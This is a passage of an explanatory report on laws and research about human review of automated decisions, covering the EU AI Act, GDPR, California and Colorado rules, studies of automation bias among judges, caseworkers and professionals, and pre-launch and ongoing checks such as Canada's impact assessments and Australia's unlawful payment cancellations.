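Article 14 does not require a person to approve each result. What Baum and Laux call corrective involvement can be enough. A benefits office could therefore have a well-trained supervisor under Article 14 and still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the supervisor never looked at most of them. The AI Act also excludes software that only runs rules written entirely by people. It probably doesn't cover Dana's income program, but it would cover the program that scored her for fraud if that program had learned its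 risk factors from data.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. One of them may be the system's operator. Systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as those at passport gates, are exempt.

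The two-person check also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of this technology, so national parliaments could remove much of the protection. An officer who mistakes a bystander for a wanted person can do serious harm within minutes, so a second look is worth some delay in most cases.

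These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including benefits and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### California and Colorado treat the same reviewer differently

California's regulations cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a human reviewer meets three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

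A business that fails the test must give notice before using the system and usually let people opt out, although it can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Passing removes these duties, which encourages businesses to employ reviewers who meet the test, but also to claim that inadequate reviewers meet it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), by contrast, applies if a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner explains in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that having a human reviewer does not automatically exempt the system. For example, a manager may make the final hiring choice but interview mainly the applicants that software ranked highest, so the ranking still helps determine who is hired.

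Another law firm, ZwillGen, suggests that a company might escape the law if someone reviewed every output alongside the inputs and applied independent judgment. The rules Colorado adopted later make this harder to argue. Under them, output can still have a material influence after the decision-maker has reviewed it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

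In Colorado, a person can ask for "meaningful human review" after an adverse outcome, but only as far as this is commercially reasonable. The state adopted its detailed rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the potential harm, the cost, technical feasibility and the supply of qualified reviewers among the relevant factors. A company that declines to review must support its position with specific evidence.

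Both states' rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), but Colorado's may not be enforceable immediately. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged Colorado's Act in federal court, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion to block it (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which gives individuals no new right to sue, so no one can enforce it in the meantime.

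Businesses also objected to the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between publication and compliance, a grace period or staged dates. He also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of the costs. The request for time is reasonable if companies must recruit and train reviewers, since a company that rushes may give the title of reviewer to whoever is available.

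### What a reviewer needs

Together, these laws and the guidance on them suggest that a reviewer needs to understand the output, consider other evidence, have enough time and be able to change the result.

Reviewers do not need to read code to understand a system's output. Colorado's Act requires access to the principal factors behind an output, its intended use, its material limitations and its categories of inputs, but not to source code or trade secrets. A reviewer who sees a fraud score of 82 must at least know whether it means that 82% of similar claims were fraudulent or only that the claim ranks above most others. The Dutch officials in the childcare affair would fail any such test because they could not see what lay behind a score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers meaningful review generally manageable for software with fixed rules and harder for machine learning, where even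 the designers may struggle to trace how the system produced a particular result.

Small mistakes show most clearly why reviewers need other evidence. The Dutch regulator gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look like fraud, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing error. An address field may be blank because the claimant has a protected address. A warehouse worker whom the software marks as underperforming may have been at the dentist. The regulator warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to take such facts into account.

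This is more demanding than the ICO's position in one of its own examples, where an HR manager reviews data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. The ICO accepts this review as meaningful involvement, but doesn't say whether the manager asked why the employee was late. A manager who only confirmed that the system had recorded four late arrivals would not learn the reason for them, such as a dentist appointment.

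However, more information does not always improve a review. Reviewers have biases, and the Dutch regulator points out that a request for further information can burden the person. Data protection law also limits what an office may collect. A sensible rule would let the reviewer look beyond the system's data when there is a reason to, such as an odd figure or a claimant's explanation, without investigating everyone.

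The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August and later revised, uses an example to address what evidence a review requires. A property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because of recorded violations, but the record omits that investigators had cleared her of some of them. Running the software again would not help, because the software would still lack that fact, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

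In another example from the draft, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the limit, then confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This fits poorly with the Act, which defines meaningful review as including considering relevant, available primary evidence. The reviewer also assumes the credit score was right. The customer has a separate right to correct inaccurate data, but to use it she would first have to know that something was wrong.

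Time gets the least attention in the statutes. The Colorado Department of Law proposed that companies complete a review within 45 days of a request, which limits the wait but does not guarantee the reviewer any minimum time with the file. California's test and Article 14 set no minimum either. The Dutch regulator does treat workload and timing as parts of a meaningful process. A fixed minimum for every case would make little sense, because a blank field takes seconds to resolve and a disputed care assessment can take a day. But a daily quota implies an average time per case, and a regulator can check whether the required work fits within it.

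To have the power to change a result, a reviewer needs independence as well as an "override" button. Under Colorado's August draft, senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the company would have to protect reviewers from retaliation. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. The draft would also bar the use of automated decision-making technology to assist in the review, so a company could not have a second program check the first and call that human review.

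A precise score can also put pressure on a reviewer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an interviewer who doubts a candidate's leadership ability, while an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer may defer to the score because it is precise, even though it is no better founded than the interviewer's own impression. An office adds to this pressure if it requires written reasons only from staff who disagree with the software.

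The Colorado draft would have required records of who reviewed a case, when, with what evidence and for what reasons. These records are more useful for judging a reviewer's power than the number of reversals. The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful, but someone who reversed every tenth case without opening the file would produce many reversals, while a careful reviewer of a good system might produce few.

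### Two hundred flagged claims a day

Suppose Ines works in a benefits office where a model trained on past cases flags claims that look wrong and recommends stopping payment. Each recommendation takes effect only if she approves it. She approves 200 a day, which leaves 144 seconds for each if she works eight hours without a break. Her screen shows a score and three reasons. She may open the full file but seldom does. She has taken a course on the software and may reject any recommendation, but rejecting one requires a written explanation, while approving it takes one click.

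Under the GDPR, Ines's formal power to say no would not be enough. She rarely considers anything beyond what the model selects, so a court or regulator could well find that the office is making 200 solely automated decisions a day. The office would then need a law that authorises those decisions and protects the claimants. Without one, the decisions would breach Article 22 even where the model was right. If a separate agency had supplied the scores, SCHUFA suggests that it might have to answer for them too.

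The ICO's draft criteria would probably lead to the same view of Ines's work, but with milder consequences. A British office could continue if it told claimants about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the model used health data, as it might for a disability benefit, the office would generally need both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a substantial public interest. Even if Ines studied 20 of the day's files closely, the other 180 would still lack meaningful human involvement.

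In a Canadian federal department, the answer would depend first on the system's level. At level II, the department could remove Ines and let the software decide. At level III, it would need her, and it could present her as the person who makes the final decision. The directive's requirement for a human decision sets no limit on her caseload, so an office could satisfy its wording with very little examination, though a claimant might still persuade a court that the procedure was unfair.

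A US federal agency would have to treat the model as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for stopping payments, and Ines's click would not change that. The agency would have to give her adequate training and give the claimants a timely human review. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, once it applies, the central issue would be whether her employer had given her the competence, authority and support to oversee the model. A quota of 200 would be strong evidence of poor support if the files normally took ten minutes to read, though it is not automatically a breach.

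Suppose Ines moves to a private lender and approves 200 recommended loan refusals a day. She may pass two parts of California's test, since she can interpret the score and has authority to change the result. The third part requires her to analyse other relevant information. Unless she does, the regulations require the lender to give applicants notice and either an opt-out or a proper appeal.

In Colorado, rejected applicants could request a review, to the extent commercially reasonable, even if Ines had read every file. But if the software flagged applications for suspected fraud rather than a risk of default, the lender could point to the Act's exclusion of activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. An applicant wrongly flagged for fraud could then have weaker rights than one flagged as likely to miss a payment. That is hard to defend, since an accusation of fraud is usually more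 damaging and an innocent applicant may be able to disprove it with a single document.

Under Colorado's approach, a rejected borrower can ask for another person to look at the case without first proving that Ines did not look at it. In Europe, a claimant who relies on Article 22 may have to dispute whether Ines's approval was real, and the best evidence, such as how long she had the file open, is in the office's own logs.

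## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Ines protects claimants only if she rejects the model's wrong recommendations and approves the right ones. Laws on meaningful involvement assume that a reviewer with enough knowledge, time and authority will usually do this. Researchers have tested this assumption on judges, recruiters, bankers, child-welfare staff and volunteers, and people often did worse than lawmakers seem to expect.

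*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the best-known challenge to such policies. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on the subject. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed the official's discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He compared these approaches with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that most of the evidence counted against all three.

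Green argues that people who are free to override an algorithm tend to discount accurate advice and rely on inaccurate advice. He cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers thought the computer's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States were too quick to override risk-assessment software. They often rejected its recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

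Green also rejects the idea that frequent overrides show good oversight. He argues that if officials often have to overrule an algorithm because it is inaccurate, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If the algorithm ignores something important, the agency should add it. His argument is convincing for recurring mistakes, such as counting early wages in the wrong month, but less so for facts that no designer could list in advance, some of which an office will always encounter.

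His survey combines experiments on laypeople with field data on officials, and it doesn't estimate how often reviewers fail overall. It gives lawmakers good reason not to assume that review is effective, but an office still has to find out how its own reviewers perform.

### How review can add errors

Human review can add more errors than it removes, even when reviewers catch most of the machine's errors and rarely reverse correct decisions. Suppose a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 300 are wrong, and reviewers check them all. If they catch 60% of the wrong decisions, they fix 180 errors and leave 120. If they also wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions, they add 194 errors. The total is then 314, which is 14 more than without review.

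This happens because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by more than thirty to one, so even a low rate of mistaken reversals produces many new errors. Let e be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, d the share of those that reviewers catch, and r the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, it is the errors that reviewers miss plus the errors that they add:

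e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·r

Review helps only if this sum is smaller than e. Cancelling e on both sides leaves the condition:

e·d > (1 − e)·r

The left side is the share of all decisions that reviewers correct, and the right side is the share they change from right to wrong. In the example, these are 0.0180 and 0.0194, so review slightly increases the number of errors. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of all reversals are correct. Here 180 out of 374 are, or 48%. An office can estimate this figure by having a separate team re-examine a sample of reversed cases, even if it doesn't know how many errors its reviewers missed.

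Whether the same reviewers help depends on how often the system is wrong, because a more accurate system leaves them fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions to spoil. With these values of d and r, they break even when the system gets about 3.2% of decisions wrong. If it got 10% of 10,000 decisions wrong, the reviewers would cut the number of errors from 1,000 to 580. If it got only 1% wrong, the reviewers would raise the number from 100 to 238.

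An office can improve these results by reviewing only cases with warning signs, such as conflicting income records. Suppose 200 of the original 300 errors fall among 1,000 such cases. Reviewers who check only those cases, with the same accuracy as before, will fix 120 errors and add 16, reducing the total from 300 to 196.

The condition counts all errors equally, which an office may not want to do. If the 180 corrected decisions would have made people lose their homes and the 194 new errors are small overpayments, the review is clearly worth having. The office can account for this difference by multiplying each side of the condition by the average harm of the errors on that side.

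It also assumes that people agree on which decisions are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, explains why they may not. In hiring, for example, the company that built the software and the employer that uses it may define fairness differently, and the accepted standard may change over time. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to the machine. The analysis concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove it.

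### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission or commission. Ines would make an error of omission if she overlooked a suspicious claim because the model had not flagged it, and an error of commission if she followed the model's recommendation to stop a payment even though the file showed the claimant was entitled to it.

People might defer to any adviser, human or machine. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence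 of automation bias.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It again made little difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

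The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits affair, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, that alertness may fade. The experiments used invented cases, so they can't show how the same officials would treat a real file after reviewing dozens of others that day.

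Selective adherence would make an average catch rate misleading. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors overall might catch 70% of those that harm the majority and far fewer of those that harm a minority. An office would notice the difference only if it measured the catch rate for each group separately.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice when they knew it might be discriminatory. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

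The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of experimental money, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train random forest models, a fairly simple kind of machine learning, to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and came to favour men strongly and Germans somewhat.

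In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose between the two applicants in each of twelve pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair model's advice and 477 had the generic model's. The advice came with an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

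The warning did not make professionals more cautious, since they were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not remove bias based on nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one.

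But they often ignored the software's advice. Even when one applicant had a much higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, or reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias. The generic model's advice still shifted the results against women, so a low rate of agreement with the software is weak evidence that people are correcting its bias.

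The payments may explain part of this. Participants earned a few euros according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and nothing for avoiding discrimination. Most would have earned more by following either model completely. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice. An employer that wants its staff to correct discriminatory advice probably has to tell them so and stop rewarding them only for results.

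### Judges and risk scores in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that helps judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The tool is much simpler than the chatbots now in wide use.

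The trial gave judges the assessment in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial.

| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Judge did not see the assessment (943 cases) | Judge saw the assessment (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
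| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose bond, tool recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose bail, tool recommended bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the assessment raised judges' agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Judges still departed from it in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient.

It is harder to find out whether reviewers decided better. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can see.

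Random assignment lets researchers measure how judges' error rates differ with and without the assessment, even though they don't know either rate. A judge makes a mistake by giving a bond to someone who then misses court or offends, or by demanding cash from someone who would have caused no trouble. Researchers can count the mistaken bonds directly. The number of mistaken demands for cash equals everyone who would have caused no trouble, minus those who received a bond and caused none. Nobody knows how many people would have caused no trouble, but because chance decided which cases came with the assessment, their share should be about the same in both groups. It therefore cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

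Seeing the tool's assessment made no significant difference to the judges' error rate. But with or without its advice, the judges made fewer errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime than they would have made by following the tool automatically. The tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judges with a large language model also gave worse results.

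By the arithmetic above, if judges who saw the tool's advice made fewer errors than the tool alone, more than half of their departures from it must have been right on those measures. This is good evidence against Green's general claim that people override algorithms in the wrong cases, but it depends partly on how errors are weighted. The comparison treats an unnecessary demand for cash as equal to a mistaken release, which favours lenient judges if most people cause no trouble. County officials who feared violent crime far more than unnecessary detention might rank the judges and the tool differently.

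An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on the judges' decisions. But it found some signs that the assessment made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. Decisions may therefore change for particular groups even when the average does not.

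Later research has not found much larger effects. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of AI in courts and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. He calls for more research into when they help. The evidence so far suggests that many judges carry on roughly as before, whereas much of the debate about risk scores assumes that judges will either obey them or correct them.

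### The call workers who noticed wrong scores

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model, gives them a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of the scores it showed staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies how the call workers responded. They had changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges the study as an exception to the general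 pattern.

The setting helps explain the result. As a normal part of the job, call workers heard the allegation, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's records. This independent evidence made a low score look odd when the call was frightening. In the Dutch childcare affair, by contrast, officials had a high score and no explanation for it.

The study also has limits. The fault was an accident, so the researchers could not assign wrong scores at random. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the model should have calculated. Workers who notice a miscalculation may still miss a bias in the model itself, because a biased model's scores would look consistent from one case to the next.

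In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Wilson and colleagues point out that the losses appeared where the AI alone outperformed the people, and that the combination brought gains where it did not. They warn that improving a model could therefore make the combined results worse.

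This fits the error arithmetic, since a reviewer has less to correct when the machine is good. The comparison was with whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, so the result doesn't mean that people in the experiments would have done better without AI. The experiments also covered many kinds of task, few of which resembled work in a benefits office, where the reviewer may be able to phone the claimant. The Allegheny and Dane County cases both suggest that a reviewer can add something when she has more information about the case than the software has.

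### Who takes the blame

Adding a person to a process can change who gets the blame, even if it doesn't change the results. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator nearest a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over what went wrong.

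Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, which the chief called sloppy. He said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the department had chosen to use the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

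The officers should have investigated properly, but almost any reviewer would miss too many errors from a system that inaccurate. Of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. Officers who caught 60% of those would still accept about 38 false matches, against at most 4 true ones. Review would easily pass the test e·d > (1 − e)·r, because almost any check improves on such a system. The test shows only whether review reduces errors, so an agency must decide separately whether the remaining errors are tolerable.

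According to Green, human review lets agencies and vendors claim credit when an algorithm works and blame its operators when it fails. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide how much support job seekers receive. When critics objected, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for its staff.

Courts can also cite human review to excuse a doubtful tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because a score serves no purpose if judges may use it only when they would have chosen the same sentence anyway. To improve sentences, the score must be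 able to change them, so its accuracy matters even when judges use their own discretion.

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what that person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, treat people with dignity, slow the process down or answer for the outcome, and these jobs need different skills and powers. Correcting errors requires the evidence and enough time to read it, whereas taking responsibility requires only a name on the file. If a law doesn't specify the job, an office can easily appoint someone who only takes responsibility and claim that errors are being corrected.

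The EDPS agrees that an organisation should not use human involvement to deflect accountability for its system. Green argues that the agency should therefore have to justify the whole system publicly before using it, an approach he calls institutional oversight.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Governments often try to improve review by explaining the software to reviewers. Explanations can help someone spot an absurd reason, but they can also make bad advice more persuasive. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. In one, the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In another, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes.

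Practice and training have also helped less than hoped. In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after receiving an explanation of the algorithm and using it over several rounds. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on automation in fields such as aviation found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. People who don't understand what a score means still need training, but completing a course is poor evidence that they can catch errors.

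Asking people to think before they see the advice has had better results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an online experiment in which an AI system advised 199 participants on changing the ingredients of a meal to make it more nutritious. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

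A benefits office could try the same approach by hiding the software's recommendation until caseworkers have recorded a provisional view. That would take longer, and caseworkers under pressure might enter whatever they expect the software to recommend. It would make most sense for cases where they have evidence that isn't available to the software.

Planting known errors among real cases addresses a separate problem, that people miss things they rarely see. Airport security services already insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which involved no AI, people searched for objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. This suggests that the catch rate d may fall as a system improves and errors become rarer, in addition to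 the effect in the error arithmetic.

In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to reduce misses of rare targets failed, but a series of short retraining sessions worked. Targets were common in these sessions, and people learned at once whether they had been right. They then kept up their performance for a while when targets became rare again. The researchers attributed the original misses to people wanting more evidence before reporting a target, rather than to seeing it less well. If the same is true of caseworkers, planted errors may make them more suspicious of every case. They would then catch more wrong decisions but also reverse more correct ones, so an office would have to measure both.

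How closely someone can check a machine's recommendations depends only partly on how many there are. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. A caseworker who answers the phone while approving recommendations may therefore miss more errors than one who approves the same number without interruption.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four small workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked marks a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had given to students' answers. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or the kinds of answers the model handled badly. They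 also wanted to know exactly what their job was and to discuss cases with colleagues.

The workshops produced ideas for better screens but did not measure whether those ideas would help people catch more errors. Even so, concentrating on doubtful cases follows the same logic as reviewing only the thousand claims with warning signs. Faas and colleagues also point out that a reviewer must want to do the job properly, which laws about training and authority can easily overlook. That motivation is harder to maintain when the checking is monotonous and reviewers never learn whether they were right.

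A remedy that works in one office may fail in another. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU AI Act, recommends using people as monitors only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in that particular case. Ines's office could begin by planting 20 known errors among the thousand recommendations she sees in a week and blocking them from taking effect. A second team could re-examine a sample of the recommendations she rejected. If she caught only 5 of the 20, the office could halve her caseload, or hide the score until she had opened the file, and then repeat the test.

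## Who reviews the system as a whole, and who can stop it?

Planted errors would show Ines's office how many of the model's mistakes she catches, but not why the model makes them. Even if she caught all twenty, she couldn't change the model. A fault built into a system keeps producing wrong results until someone who controls the system corrects the fault or switches the system off.

Built-in faults are also hard to spot one case at a time. Suppose the rule that counts early wages in the wrong month affects 4,000 people in a year, and 3% of them appeal. If forty tribunal members share those 120 appeals equally, each gets three, probably months apart and mixed in with hundreds of others. The tribunal never sees the other 3,880 cases. A reviewer inside the benefits office may also miss the fault if her guidance defines income the way the software does, because every wrong refusal will then look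 correct to her.

Agencies can also concede cases they expect to lose. If the ministry restores Dana's supplement before the hearing, she has no reason to continue, and no judge rules on the definition of income. The ministry may do this in good faith, but the complaints most likely to expose a fault still tend to end first.

Someone therefore has to examine the system itself. Several bodies can do so, at different times and with different evidence, but few can stop it.

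| Control | Who acts | Main evidence | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, Canada | The department | A scored questionnaire | Senior approval needed before launch at levels III and IV |
| Impact assessment, EU AI Act | The organisation using the system | Its own account of uses and risks | None, since launch needs no approval |
| Monitoring | The agency | Logs, samples, complaints | The agency's head can usually pause it |
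| Audit | A national audit office | Files, data, interviews | None; reports to parliament |
| Privacy supervision, EU | A data protection authority | Complaints, inspections | Can ban the use of personal data |
| Tribunal appeal | A tribunal member | One claimant's case | None beyond that case |
| Court case | A judge | Evidence and argument from both sides | Can rule the scheme unlawful |
| Ombudsman investigation, Australia | The Ombudsman | Complaints, documents, interviews | None; makes recommendations |
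| Royal commission, Australia | A commissioner | Sworn testimony, compelled documents | None; makes recommendations |

### Approval before launch

A system is easiest to stop before anyone depends on it. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it must justify that choice in writing. The agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it must produce evidence that their oversight works and that the algorithm improves their decisions. It must then publish the justification and wait for public review and approval before using the system.

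Green's proposal reverses the usual burden of proof. Many of the policies he surveyed let an agency go ahead as long as a person takes part, whereas he would count missing evidence against the launch. Before giving caseworkers 200 recommendations a day, Ines's office would have had to test whether they could catch the model's errors.

Some of this evidence comes only from use. An office can test the software on old files, but that won't show how caseworkers behave after six months of flagged claims. A small pilot would help, especially if the approval lapsed on a fixed date unless the results were good. It also matters who gives the approval. A parliamentary committee may lack the time or the expertise, and residents may reject an accurate tool, as they did in Flint. Manual procedures don't face the same scrutiny, so a long approval process for software could keep a worse manual procedure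 in place. That is a reason to make the process quick for low-stakes systems, but a weak reason to skip it for software that can stop someone's income.

Canada already requires some of this. Under its directive, federal departments complete an impact assessment by answering a questionnaire about the project, the data and the likely effects on people. Some answers add to a risk score, while those about precautions such as consultation and testing add to a mitigation score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points may take 15% off its risk score. A final score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the project at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III and anything higher at level IV.

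A system with a risk score of 56% therefore starts at level III, but good precautions move it to level II, where the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The precautions deserve some credit, but they don't make losing a benefit less serious for the person who loses it, and that person may be the one who most needs a human decision.

The department must publish the assessment before it starts using the system. At level II and above, it must normally also arrange a peer review by at least one qualified expert, or two at level IV, and publish the review or a plain-language summary. The expert may come from a university, another public body, a non-profit or a contractor. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

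Publication gives outsiders something to check, an advantage over a confidential assessment. But the department answers the questions and chooses the reviewer, and nobody outside the government has to agree. The process is therefore weaker than the democratic approval Green wants.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment before the first use of many high-risk systems. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use such systems to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, who it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. They must also set out how people will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs, including how those affected can complain.

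The organisation then notifies the national authority that supervises AI products, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. Public bodies must put a summary in an EU database. The section of the database for policing and migration is closed to the public. Like Article 14, Article 27 will not apply to benefits systems until December 2027.

Its larger gap is that the Act excludes fixed-rule software, so a ministry could launch Dana's income program without an Article 27 assessment. Canada's directive covers automated decisions whatever the technology. The Canadian approach is better here because the two most damaging Australian cases below involved fixed rules and fairly simple arithmetic.

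### Checks while the system runs

A system that was lawful at launch can become unlawful without any change to its code. This happened with Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which requires people on unemployment payments to search for work and attend appointments. In 2022 parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off someone who didn't meet these requirements. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody added that discretion to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. People had wrongly assumed that the employment department staff who drafted the law knew how the system worked.

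Nobody noticed the fault from April 2022 until September 2023, when external lawyers raised it while advising the department on something else. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the department's own quality checks had missed it. Checks that compare the program's results with its specification can easily miss such a fault, because the program was doing exactly what its old specification required. To find the fault, someone had to compare the specification with the new law.

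The department's Secretary, its most senior official, paused the cancellations in July 2024, almost ten months after the lawyers' warning. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports 964 unlawful cancellations. IDM's figure of 9,642 people is probably a copying error.

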